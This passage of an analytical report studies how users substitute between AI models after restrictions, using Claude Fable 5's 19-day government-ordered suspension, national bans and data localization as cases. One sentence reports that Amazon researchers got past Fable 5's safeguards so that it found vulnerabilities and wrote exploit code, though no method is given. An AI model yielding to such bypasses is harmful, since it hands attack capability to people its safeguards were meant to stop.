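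Some earlier restrictions also caused a public backlash. In February 2023, the American company Luka removed erotic role-play from Replika, its companion chatbot. Many users were distraught, and some moved to rival apps. In March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February. The rival apps were commercial services much like Replika, and several were American, so users could leave Replika without switching to a foreign model.

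Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that the British company Stability AI released in November 2022, is closer to the open-weight case. The company had filtered sexual images out of its training data, and many users complained. The obvious substitute was version 1.5 of the same model, which they had already downloaded and could keep using. Stability AI relaxed the filter two weeks later in version 2.1. But version 2.0 also used a new component for interpreting prompts, which made it worse at imitating artists' styles and gave users a reason to stay with 1.5 that was unrelated to the filter.

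In November 2025, the American company Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Adults could continue these conversations without changing providers, but minors had to lie about their age, use another service or stop.

The public evidence on these three cases is mainly complaints and company announcements, so it doesn't provide a leakage rate for any of them. The cases do show that the nearest substitute can be a domestic rival or an older version of the same product.

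### Verified access

Anthropic's main remedy for professionals is to check who they are and then relax the filters. On the day it launched Fable 5, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity safeguards. It also planned to let a small number of life scientists use the model without the biology filter but with the cybersecurity filter in place.

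Anthropic has since added broader programs. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Security workers can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for Opus if filters keep blocking their legitimate defensive work. But its help page still advises against using Fable models for professional biology research and drug development.

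Verified access is for people with the strongest legitimate reasons to leave. If it works, it could reduce the number of users who leave without loosening the filter for everyone else. Its main weakness is that people have to apply before they need it, and a company that discovers a break-in at night can't wait for approval. Students and independent researchers may also lack the credentials to qualify. Attackers shouldn't qualify either, so the program does nothing to stop them from switching to an open-weight model.

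Gomes predicted that more activity would stay where auditors can see it if a restriction came with a monitored alternative. Anthropic could use verified access to test part of that prediction. It could compare how much biology or security work applicants do on Claude before and after approval, using those still waiting as the comparison group. It would also have to ask both groups which other models they use, since its own records only cover Claude.

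## The 19-day suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, whether or not they had complained about its filters. Because they didn't choose to lose the model, what they used instead is the closest thing to experimental evidence on what users switch to. Among developers who kept labeling their work with the Claude model they used, most moved to Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, also gained many users during those weeks, but Z.ai released it four days into the suspension, and as a new model it would have attracted many of them anyway.

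### The order and the return

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

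Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order. Legal commentators cited in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) saw it as the first time anyone had enforced export controls by cutting people off from an AI model already in service. Such controls normally stop companies from sending chips or model weights abroad.

Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says their method got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit code. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a large stake in the dispute. The government did not publish its letter. Tech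 Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos.

Accounts differ on when the suspension ended. According to Anthropic's page, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's apps and developer platform on 1 July. Customers who bought it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer. Some American organizations had already regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved it on 26 June.

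Many subscribers would have used Fable 5 less in late June even without the order. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to include it in subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge for it through usage credits. When the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limits on it through 7 July, after which they needed credits. A comparison with the launch week therefore overstates how much the order reduced subscription use.

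Before the suspension ended, the government also asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied and opened it on 26 June to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The public got it on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). Nobody lost a model they were already using, so this restriction has no measurable diversion ratio. But it meant that people looking to replace Fable 5 in the last days of June couldn't choose OpenAI's newest model.

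| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | |
| 12 June | Order and suspension | |
| 13 June | | Z.ai gives GLM-5.2 to subscribers of its coding plan |
| 16 June | | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2's weights |
| 23 June | Planned removal from subscriptions | |
| 26 June | | GPT-5.6 opens to around 20 companies |
| 30 June | Government lifts the controls | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5 |
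| 1 July | Return | |
| 9 July | | GPT-5.6 opens to everyone |
| 16 July | | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 |

### What Fable 5's first users did next

The most detailed evidence comes from GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Developers there propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and merging the request adds the change. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line naming the model that helped. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (November 2026), Yining Hua used these lines to follow 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

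In those three days, 82.3 percent of the Fable users' Claude-labeled pull requests named Fable 5. During the suspension, 0.9 percent named Fable 5 and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. After the suspension ended, only 26.9 percent named Fable 5.

These developers seem to have lost little by moving to Opus. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Opus 4.8 had scored 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a widely used coding benchmark. In a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, the developers who opened them had merged 95 percent themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. A merge is therefore weak evidence of the code's quality, but it does show that the developer was satisfied enough to keep the code and so had little reason to look for another provider.

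The sample contains only work that carries a Claude label, so the 74.6 percent is not a diversion ratio. A developer who moved entirely to DeepSeek or to OpenAI's coding agent would drop out of the sample. If half the group had left Anthropic and the other half had all moved to Opus, Opus's measured share would have been even higher.

Hua's appendix helps with this, because it covers everything the same developers opened, labeled or not.

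| | Before Fable 5 | Three days with Fable 5 | Suspension | After the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per day | 4.8 | About 10 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Share with a Claude label | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of labeled pull requests that named Fable 5 | 0% | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |

(The figure of about 10 follows from the 9,202 pull requests the group opened in those three days.)

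Developers opened slightly more pull requests during the suspension than before Fable 5's launch. But only 84 of the 253 developers active during the suspension opened any with a Claude label. For the rest of the work, Hua couldn't see which agent, if any, had been involved.

These figures put very loose limits on how much work left Claude. The share of the group's pull requests naming Fable 5 fell from 13.6 percent to almost zero, while the share with any other Claude label rose from 2.9 to 6.6 percent, offsetting about 27 percent of the drop. The other 73 percent could have gone to Claude without a label, to another company's agent or to no agent. However, the total share with a Claude label was 6.7 percent both in the weeks before the launch and during the suspension, so that comparison shows no loss.

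The earlier baseline is probably better. Hua selected the 297 developers because they had opened a labeled pull request during the three launch days, so their activity and their use of Claude labels were bound to look unusually high in that period. Some decline would have followed even without an order. Most Claude work also carries no model label. Of 1,219 merged pull requests whose underlying code changes named a Claude model, only 1 percent repeated the name in the description, where Hua searched for it.

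Other coding agents leave their own signatures on GitHub. Searching the same developers' work for those signatures would show directly how many moved to OpenAI or to a Chinese model. Outsiders can't do this with the published data, because Hua replaced the developers' names with codes to protect their privacy.

The low share after the return could also have causes other than users switching to foreign models. Sonnet 5 had just come out, subscribers faced a cap and then extra charges, and the new cybersecurity filter sent some ordinary coding requests to Opus. The figure is also partly an artifact, because a third of the labeled pull requests in those two weeks named no model, and most of these came from one developer who used a custom label. Among the pull requests that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41 percent. That is still half its launch share, but the data include only Claude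 models, so the work that didn't return to Fable in these data went to other Claude models.

### Anthropic's loss and GLM's gain on OpenRouter

OpenRouter's traffic includes the rivals missing from the GitHub data. *Quantitative Analysis*, an online tally of the platform's daily figures, groups the input tokens of 446 models by developer for each week of June.

| Developer | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
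|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent together | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| All tokens, in trillions | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points between the launch week and the end of June, while GLM gained 6.7. According to the tally, GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but also with several others.

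Anthropic's weekly use fell slightly, from 5.95 to 5.63 trillion tokens, while GLM's reached about 2.1 trillion. Even if all 0.32 trillion lost tokens had gone to GLM, they would account for only about 15 percent of GLM's use. But the platform was growing, and without the suspension Anthropic might have grown with it, so the size of its loss depends on what share of the platform's use it would have kept.

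| What Anthropic would have had in the last week of June | Shortfall, in trillions of tokens | Shortfall as a share of GLM's use |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of tokens as in the launch week | 0.32 | 15% |
| Its 19.1% share from before the launch | 0.48 | 22% |
| Its 20.7% share from the launch week | 0.99 | 46% |

So on fairly generous assumptions, less than half of GLM's use could have come from Anthropic's customers. The 46 percent figure is not a strict ceiling, because Fable 5 was available for only about three days of the launch week and might have raised Anthropic's share further if it had stayed available. On a similar service run by Vercel, developers were sending 22 requests to Fable 5 for every 100 they sent to Opus 4.8 after only four days, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). However, use of Anthropic's models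 in late June, at 5.63 trillion tokens, was about a trillion higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out.

The tally also contains small errors. It lists GLM at zero before the new release, but its own daily figures show the older GLM-5.1 processing about 63 billion tokens a day. The weekly figures seem to cover only GLM-5.2. With both models included, GLM grew from roughly 0.4 to 2.3 trillion tokens a week, and the 46 percent becomes about 51 percent of the growth. The eight developers' shares also add up to 99.9 percent in the launch week, which leaves no room for GLM-5.1 or other developers. If the tally left some models out of that week's total, Anthropic's real share was below 20.7 percent and the table overstates its largest shortfall.

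These percentages are shares of GLM's use or growth, not of Anthropic's loss, so none of them is a leakage rate. OpenAI's use grew by about 0.6 trillion weekly tokens over the same two weeks, nearly twice Anthropic's absolute loss. The table would look the same whether the departing customers all went to OpenAI or all went to GLM. Some may also have left OpenRouter to buy Opus directly from Anthropic.

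The combined share of the five Chinese developers that the tally lists fell from 67.6 to 65.8 percent during the suspension. GLM gained 6.7 percentage points, but the other four together lost 8.5. Unlisted developers gained nearly 5 points, and if all of them were Chinese, the total Chinese share would have risen by about 3 points. Either way, GLM may have taken most of its new customers from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent, whose users had no reason to care about an order against Anthropic.

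While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenRouter's customers as a whole made no shift comparable to the July jump in Chinese models' share of American companies' tokens. The tally doesn't separate customers by country, so American companies could still have behaved differently from the rest.

### A release in the same week

GLM-5.2 would have been popular whenever it was released. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* ranks it first among open-weight models and third among all available models on the Intelligence Index. It also cost far less than its American rivals. *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026) adds that its context window was a million tokens, up from 200,000 for GLM-5.1, which matters a great deal to agents working on large codebases.

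OpenRouter's customers lost Fable 5 on the evening of 12 June but couldn't use GLM-5.2 there until 16 June. If the suspension alone had been pushing people toward GLM, use of the older GLM-5.1 should have started to rise in between. Instead it fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to 42 billion on Saturday, 36 billion on Sunday and 50 billion on Monday. Use of GLM models jumped to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 was released, and reached 600 billion on Wednesday, so the surge clearly began with the release. The earlier fall is not strong evidence that the suspension alone had no effect, because only one of the three days was a working day and GLM-5.1 was a much weaker substitute for Fable 5.

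Use of the older GLM-5.1 also surged, reaching 345 billion tokens on 17 June, about five times its normal level, before collapsing by the 19th. Software may have sent requests to the old model while the new one was overloaded, or developers may have tried both. The tally can't distinguish between these explanations, and either could be true without any Fable users having switched.

Chinese releases have also produced jumps this large when no suspension was in effect. DeepSeek's share of all tokens on Vercel's platform rose from under 1 percent to 17 percent in May, the month before the order (Vercel, *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*, 2026). After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Chinese models' global share rose from 3 to 13 percent in two months, according to a RAND study of website visits that Reuters reporters Chen and Soni describe.

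The suspension may still have boosted GLM-5.2's launch. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Z.ai took advantage of it at once, writing on social media that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". The company's shares rose by more than 30 percent in a day. Some of the experts Chen and Soni spoke to thought the order against Anthropic and the delay of GPT-5.6 had increased global demand for GLM-5.2. Others pointed to the rising cost of closed models, which the order did not cause.

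Total traffic can't show whether the suspension made a launch that would have succeeded anyway a fifth larger, but account records could. OpenRouter and Vercel know which customers used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June, and which customers with similar workloads stayed on Opus 4.8. Both groups could try GLM-5.2 from the same day at the same price. If the suspension pushed people toward it, the former Fable users should have adopted it more often than the Opus users. Neither company has published this comparison, and it would miss customers who never used Fable 5 but started looking for alternatives because the order alarmed them.

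### What came back in July

Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to its level before the suspension. Customers there can switch models by changing one line of code, so the recovery is evidence that the suspension did not drive a large amount of work to foreign models for good. But nine in ten of the teams that used Fable 5 in July had never used it before, and Vercel concludes that "the customers were different".

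How many of the original teams came back depends on how many teams used Fable 5 before the suspension and how many used it in July. Suppose 100 teams used it before the suspension. If 1,000 teams used it in July and nine in ten were new, then all 100 of the original teams came back. If only 200 teams used it in July, 20 came back and 80 didn't. Vercel doesn't give the number of teams, but the July group was very likely much larger, because those teams had a month to try the model and the original teams had less than four days.

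Spending is a clearer measure of who lost business. Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel was 65 percent in May, 61 percent in June and 65 percent in July. The dip is consistent with customers being able to buy its most expensive model for less than four days in June, but Vercel notes that June was in line with April, when there was no suspension. Any loss was therefore within the normal monthly variation.

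In July, open-weight models' share of spending on Vercel more than doubled to 8.6 percent, almost entirely because of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Google, which was not subject to any order, accounted for most of the share that the big American developers lost. Moonshot's volume more than quadrupled that month, when Fable 5 was back on sale. GLM's continued growth after 1 July is hard to attribute to the suspension, which had ended, unless customers from June were still moving work over.

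Customers who didn't return to Fable 5 did not necessarily switch to a foreign model. Two months after the launch, Fable 5 accounted for 11 percent of what companies spent on Anthropic's models, according to Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Opus 4.8 ranked first, at 28 percent, in the July billing data from Ramp that Willison quotes. Fable 5 was available again, but these companies mostly bought cheaper Claude models.

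### What developers do when a model retires

Providers regularly retire old models, which offers a baseline for how developers switch when forced to without a government order. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub for code changes that replaced models retired by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and matched 5,139 of them to an official announcement. Two people who checked a sample of 300 agreed that only 62 percent were genuine migrations, so Kim adjusted the main estimates for false matches.

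In 8 percent of the 2,236 changes that named the new model, developers moved to a different provider (7 percent after the adjustment). In another 16 percent, they added a second provider and kept the first. In 68 to 74 percent, they stayed with the provider that had just retired their model, and usually took the successor it recommended. Developers whose software had broken were no more likely to leave than the others.

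If the 8 percent rate applied to Vercel's early numbers, fewer than two of every 22 requests to Fable 5 would have gone to another provider, some of them to OpenAI or Google. The 16 percent who added a provider could also have sent it some work, so more than 8 percent of use could have moved.

Fable 5's users may have been more inclined to leave than the developers Kim studied. A retired model is usually old and its recommended replacement is better, whereas Fable 5's users had to accept a weaker model. Retirements also follow a published schedule, while after a sudden order, a developer who worries about which model might disappear next may want a supplier outside the government's reach. And Kim studied open-source projects, many of them small, whose owners may never have compared providers.

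The baseline is useful mainly because it shows how strongly developers favor the default. Most changed only the model name. Opus 4.8 was just as easy to choose in June, and Anthropic was already using it as Fable 5's fallback.

### From 19 days to a lasting rule

A permanent restriction would give customers who are slow to switch time to leave. In Kim's data, the median replacement came 39 days after the old model had shut down, more than twice the length of the suspension. Among developers who replaced the model only after the shutdown, 27 percent did so within a month. Tiezhen Wang, formerly of Hugging Face, told Chen and Soni that companies typically need several months to migrate AI systems. People who use Claude Code can change models in seconds, and the developers Hua studied stopped using Fable 5 within a day. The suspension is therefore better evidence about people who use models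 directly than about products with a model built in.

Hardly any such products depended on Fable 5. The research firm Forrester, cited in *Quantitative Analysis*, judged that Anthropic's direct losses would be limited because companies had had only 72 hours to build the model into their systems. An order against Opus 4.8, which had been out for two weeks and had many more users, would have disrupted far more work and removed the model that absorbed most of the visible demand in June. Suspending every leading American model at once would leave customers to choose between weaker domestic models, foreign models and no model at all. The Fable 5 suspension offers almost no evidence about how they would choose.

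In Kim's data, 13 percent of developers who moved before the shutdown date changed provider, compared with 7 percent of those who moved after it. Kim treats the two rates as the same, and the difference may well be due to chance. If it is real, time to plan may make people more willing to leave, and a rule announced a year ahead could cause more switching than an overnight order, even though it would break less software.

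In other ways, a sudden order could do more damage than a stable rule. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the suspension's lasting harm is to trust, because customers in Europe and Asia are now looking for less erratic suppliers. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that companies and governments would explore non-US models until they knew Washington's criteria for approving models. He named France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere and capable Chinese models. A published rule with clear criteria would remove some of that uncertainty while keeping whatever limits the government considered necessary.

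This loss of trust could affect a bank in Seoul that had never tried Fable 5 as much as an early user, and it might take a year to appear in the bank's purchases. Neither Hua's comparison nor the June traffic could detect it. But the argument needs its own evidence, such as contracts that name the suspension as a reason for choosing another supplier. So far it rests mostly on analysts' predictions. One of the more modest comes from Poe Zhao, a technology analyst who told Chen and Soni to expect "partial routing, not overnight replacement" of OpenAI and Anthropic.

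Chinese suppliers carry a political risk too. *Sovereign by necessity?* points out that Beijing could restrict its companies' future models, which would hurt countries that treat Chinese open-weight releases as insurance against American pressure. Copies already downloaded would keep working but fall behind newer models.

A second suspension might produce more substitution than the first, even if it were just as short, because customers who set up an account with another provider in response to the June order would have an alternative ready on the first day. In Kim's study, 16 percent of developers set up such an account after a model retirement.

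## Countries cut off from American models, national bans and data localization

The Fable 5 suspension was too short for most companies to rebuild their software around another model. American AI companies don't serve China, Russia or Cuba, so people there have had years to find alternatives. DeepSeek is far more popular in those countries than in Europe or North America, which fits the substitution argument. But DeepSeek is also free and comes preinstalled on some Chinese phones, and many scientists in these countries appear to have kept using ChatGPT through workarounds. National bans and data-localization laws, which require data to stay in a country, can also push people away from American services, though not always toward Chinese models.

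### American companies that withhold their models

In ChatGPT's early days, people needed an internet address and a phone number from a country on OpenAI's permitted list to open an account, and the list did not include China, Russia or Iran. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that OpenAI began blocking unsupported countries more strictly on 9 July 2024, after repeatedly detecting developers' traffic from China. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu (now Z.ai) had already offered free tokens to developers who switched to their models. The companies evidently expected to gain customers, but the offers don't show how many they gained.

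In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. This rule could serve as a natural experiment. A Chinese-owned company in Singapore lost access to Claude while a locally owned competitor kept it, and both could buy the same alternatives at the same prices. If use of DeepSeek and Qwen then grew faster among the Chinese-owned companies, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the rule's effect. Anthropic knows which customers it cut off, but it can't tell from its own records what they used next.

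### Where DeepSeek is most popular

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), which has the broadest country estimates, puts DeepSeek's market share at 89 percent in China, 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. Euronews (2026) reports that DeepSeek also did well in Syria, Iran, Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger. Its share was low in Europe and North America.

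The Chinese figure is weak evidence about American companies' decisions, because China's government also restricts foreign AI services and DeepSeek is a local product. Belarus, Cuba and Russia provide better evidence. Sanctions probably help DeepSeek there by keeping American services out and by making foreign subscriptions hard to pay for. DeepSeek's chatbot requires no subscription or credit card.

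Price and marketing matter even where nobody blocks American models. Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek use is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. OpenAI offers ChatGPT in Uganda and Zimbabwe, so a block can't explain DeepSeek's popularity there. Microsoft points to DeepSeek's free service and to promotion by Huawei, including deals with telecom companies. ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026) adds that in many places where DeepSeek was popular, it was also the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. Chinese phones sell well in Russia too, so some people there may use DeepSeek because it came on their phones.

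Language explains less of the pattern. Cubans and Spaniards both speak Spanish, yet DeepSeek has about half the market in Cuba and very little of it in Europe. A better comparison would be with a Spanish-speaking country that has similar incomes to Cuba and access to ChatGPT. In South Korea, language seems to have helped American companies. On the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. AI use in South Korea rose quickly, and few Koreans use DeepSeek.

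Restrictions on DeepSeek also widen the gap between countries. Australia, Germany and the United States have tried to limit its use over alleged security risks, so German policy may explain part of the difference between Russia and Germany.

Even a perfect estimate of DeepSeek's market share would not reveal how many people switched to it because they lost American models. Suppose 100 people in a country would use AI if every service were available. After American companies block the country, 31 still reach American models through workarounds, 39 use DeepSeek and 30 use no AI. DeepSeek then has 56 percent of the remaining users, as in Belarus. The diversion ratio depends on how popular DeepSeek would have been without the block:

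| | American models | DeepSeek | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the block | 31 | 39 | 30 |
| Without it, if few people would have chosen DeepSeek | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| Without it, if DeepSeek would have been popular anyway | 70 | 30 | 0 |

In the first of the two cases without a block, American companies lose 54 users and DeepSeek gains 24, a diversion ratio of 44 percent. In the second, they lose 39 and DeepSeek gains 9, a ratio of 23 percent. Microsoft's figures are compatible with both cases.

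The number of people who give up could be large, since AI use is low overall in Belarus and Cuba. But Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the share of people using AI rose by 31 percent in Iran, 28 percent in Belarus and 25 percent in Russia between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18 percent worldwide. These countries may be catching up from a low level, and the figures don't show which models the new users chose.

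### Scientists who used ChatGPT anyway

People who lose legal access to a model can also keep using it illicitly. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of this in scientific papers. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a program to tell the two versions apart by patterns such as ChatGPT's early overuse of "delve". They then ran the program on papers scientists had posted online before journal publication.

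By August 2023 the program detected ChatGPT use in about 22 percent of papers from China, compared with 11 percent from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. The gap opened before Baidu released Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese alternative, to the general public at the end of that month.

| Papers | First ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch | Whole period to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | No difference | 7.9 percentage points higher in restricted countries |
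| Computing, physics, mathematics and other fields | 2.1 points lower, not statistically clear | 2.2 points higher |

During the first ten weeks, ChatGPT was the only major chatbot open to the public, so the program could hardly have been detecting a rival. Scientists in restricted countries seem to have used ChatGPT about as much as those elsewhere. Bao and colleagues describe a market that emerged to sell accounts, foreign phone numbers and access through intermediaries.

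High use doesn't prove that the restrictions had no effect, because Chinese scientists may have wanted ChatGPT more than others did. Many of them have to publish in English, and ChatGPT is good at improving English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries over the whole period. But more than 80 percent of the papers from restricted countries came from China, so the comparison is largely between China and unrestricted Asian countries. Any other reason for Chinese scientists to use ChatGPT more would affect the result. The program also detects only polished abstracts and would miss a scientist who used ChatGPT just for coding.

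Still, the results make it unlikely that most of these scientists gave up ChatGPT when OpenAI refused to serve them. A scientist who uses a borrowed account is still an OpenAI user, so the diversion formula doesn't count them as having left. ChatGPT's filters still apply to their requests, although OpenAI may not know who or where they are. Switching has probably become more common relative to evasion since then, because OpenAI tightened its blocks in 2024 and a scientist in Shanghai can now use a much better Chinese model without buying an account from a stranger.

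### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT, arguing that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. The ban took effect the next day and ended on 28 April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns. The ban was meant to protect privacy, not safety, but it is a useful natural experiment because it removed a popular model from one country while it stayed available in neighboring countries.

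Two teams of economists used public GitHub activity to measure the effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published a first analysis within weeks, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), and later replaced it with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues published *Beyond Code* in 2025.

| Analysis | Developers | Comparison countries | Time after the ban began | Main result for Italy |
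|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | More than 8,000 | Austria, France | First two working days | Software releases about 50% less likely among developers who listed an organization |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | More than 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No clear effect on overall output |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four weeks | Output 6.4% lower |

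The 50 percent figure refers only to releases, the finished versions of software that developers publish for others to install, not to the amount of code Italian programmers wrote. On an average day, about 2.4 percent of the developers who listed an organization published a release, and the ban cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their other activity showed no clear change. Releases had recovered by the next three working days.

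The later analyses differ on how losing ChatGPT affected beginners. In the 2024 version, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that developers with newer accounts were about 10 percent more likely to do some productive work in the first two working days without ChatGPT. They suggest that faulty code from ChatGPT may have been slowing beginners down. But Bonabi and colleagues found that output fell by 15 percent among the newest quarter of developers.

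Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to reveal the full effect of a ban. That can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because they estimate a drop of 8.7 percent in the first week, larger than their estimate for the whole month. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a developer did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much each developer did in a week. A developer who made three changes in a day instead of ten would look unaffected under the first measure.

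The evidence that many Italians tried to get around the ban is stronger. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries. Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day and averaged about 21 points above normal over the week. Use of Tor bridges, a hard-to-detect way of hiding one's location, rose by about 9 percent. These figures cover all Italian internet users, and a search doesn't show that the person succeeded in reaching ChatGPT. Releases may have recovered quickly because developers got around the ban, but developers may also have learned to manage without ChatGPT for a few weeks.

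Kreitmeir and Raschky did not measure whether anyone switched to another model. They write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues say Italians had no other general-purpose chatbot available, since Bard did not reach the EU until July 2023 and Claude did not reach Europe until May 2024. Those dates make the second account more convincing for Bard and Claude, but Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy.

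Bonabi and colleagues tested whether Italian developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a paid code-completion tool that fully supported only some programming languages. If many had replaced ChatGPT with Copilot, the ban should have reduced output less in projects that used those languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used only supported languages and by 8.5 percent in projects that used none. Bonabi and colleagues consider these effects similar and conclude that there was no substantial switch. But the difference is in the direction that switching would produce, and its margin of error is roughly 9 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed some switching.

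Even if these developers had switched completely to Copilot, they would still have been using an American company's product and an OpenAI model. They could hardly have moved to a Chinese chatbot in April 2023, when even people in China needed an invitation to use Ernie Bot. The Italian ban is therefore good evidence that people quickly look for workarounds, but not of how many would download a Chinese model today.

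### Why data localization favors open weights

Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to summarize patient records, but the law forbids sending those records abroad. It can't use a closed model that runs only in American data centers. Either the provider has to offer the model from a data center inside the country, or the hospital has to run a model itself. If it downloads an open-weight model, it can run it on its own computers without sending any records outside the building.

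Closed providers can adapt to these laws in large markets. OpenAI began offering European business customers local data storage in February 2025. Local storage may not be enough if the law also requires local processing, and many countries don't have suitable data centers. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centers that serve outside customers) in only 39 countries, of which only 30 had regions with the specialized chips that AI models need. Elsewhere, a small open-weight model on an ordinary server may be the only practical way to comply.

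Gomes acknowledges the objection that AI is becoming much cheaper to use. The cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower costs make a foreign provider's service more attractive, but they also make it easier for a hospital to run a model on its own equipment. A strict localization law rules out the foreign service regardless of its price.

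A data localization law doesn't favor Chinese models over American ones. A hospital can comply equally well with Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama or a model from France's Mistral, but it would break the law by using DeepSeek's own app, which sends data to China. Localization therefore pushes users from foreign services, including Chinese ones, toward open weights from any country.

Some governments also want to be sure that no foreign government can switch off a model they depend on, a concern that grew after the June 2026 order against Fable 5. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that most countries can realistically control where a model runs and what happens to the data, but can't train a leading model of their own. Frontier training costs grow by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The article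 recommends open-weight models as insurance, along with negotiated access guarantees and computing capacity shared among neighboring countries.

Organizations that wanted more control over their models have made a variety of choices:

| Organization | Date | Model | Origin of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 hospitals in China | Early 2025 | DeepSeek | China |
| Sarvam, the company India's government chose to build a national model | May 2025 | Sarvam-M, based on Mistral Small | France |
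| Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing center | September 2025 | Apertus, trained from scratch | Switzerland |
| A state-backed university and the company G42 in the United Arab Emirates | September 2025 | K2 Think, based on Qwen | China |
| AI Singapore, a national program | November 2025 | A new version of SEA-LION, based on Qwen | China |
| HSBC, a British bank | December 2025 | Mistral's commercial models, run on the bank's own systems | France |
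| French armed forces ministry | January 2026 | Mistral's models, run on French-controlled computers | France |

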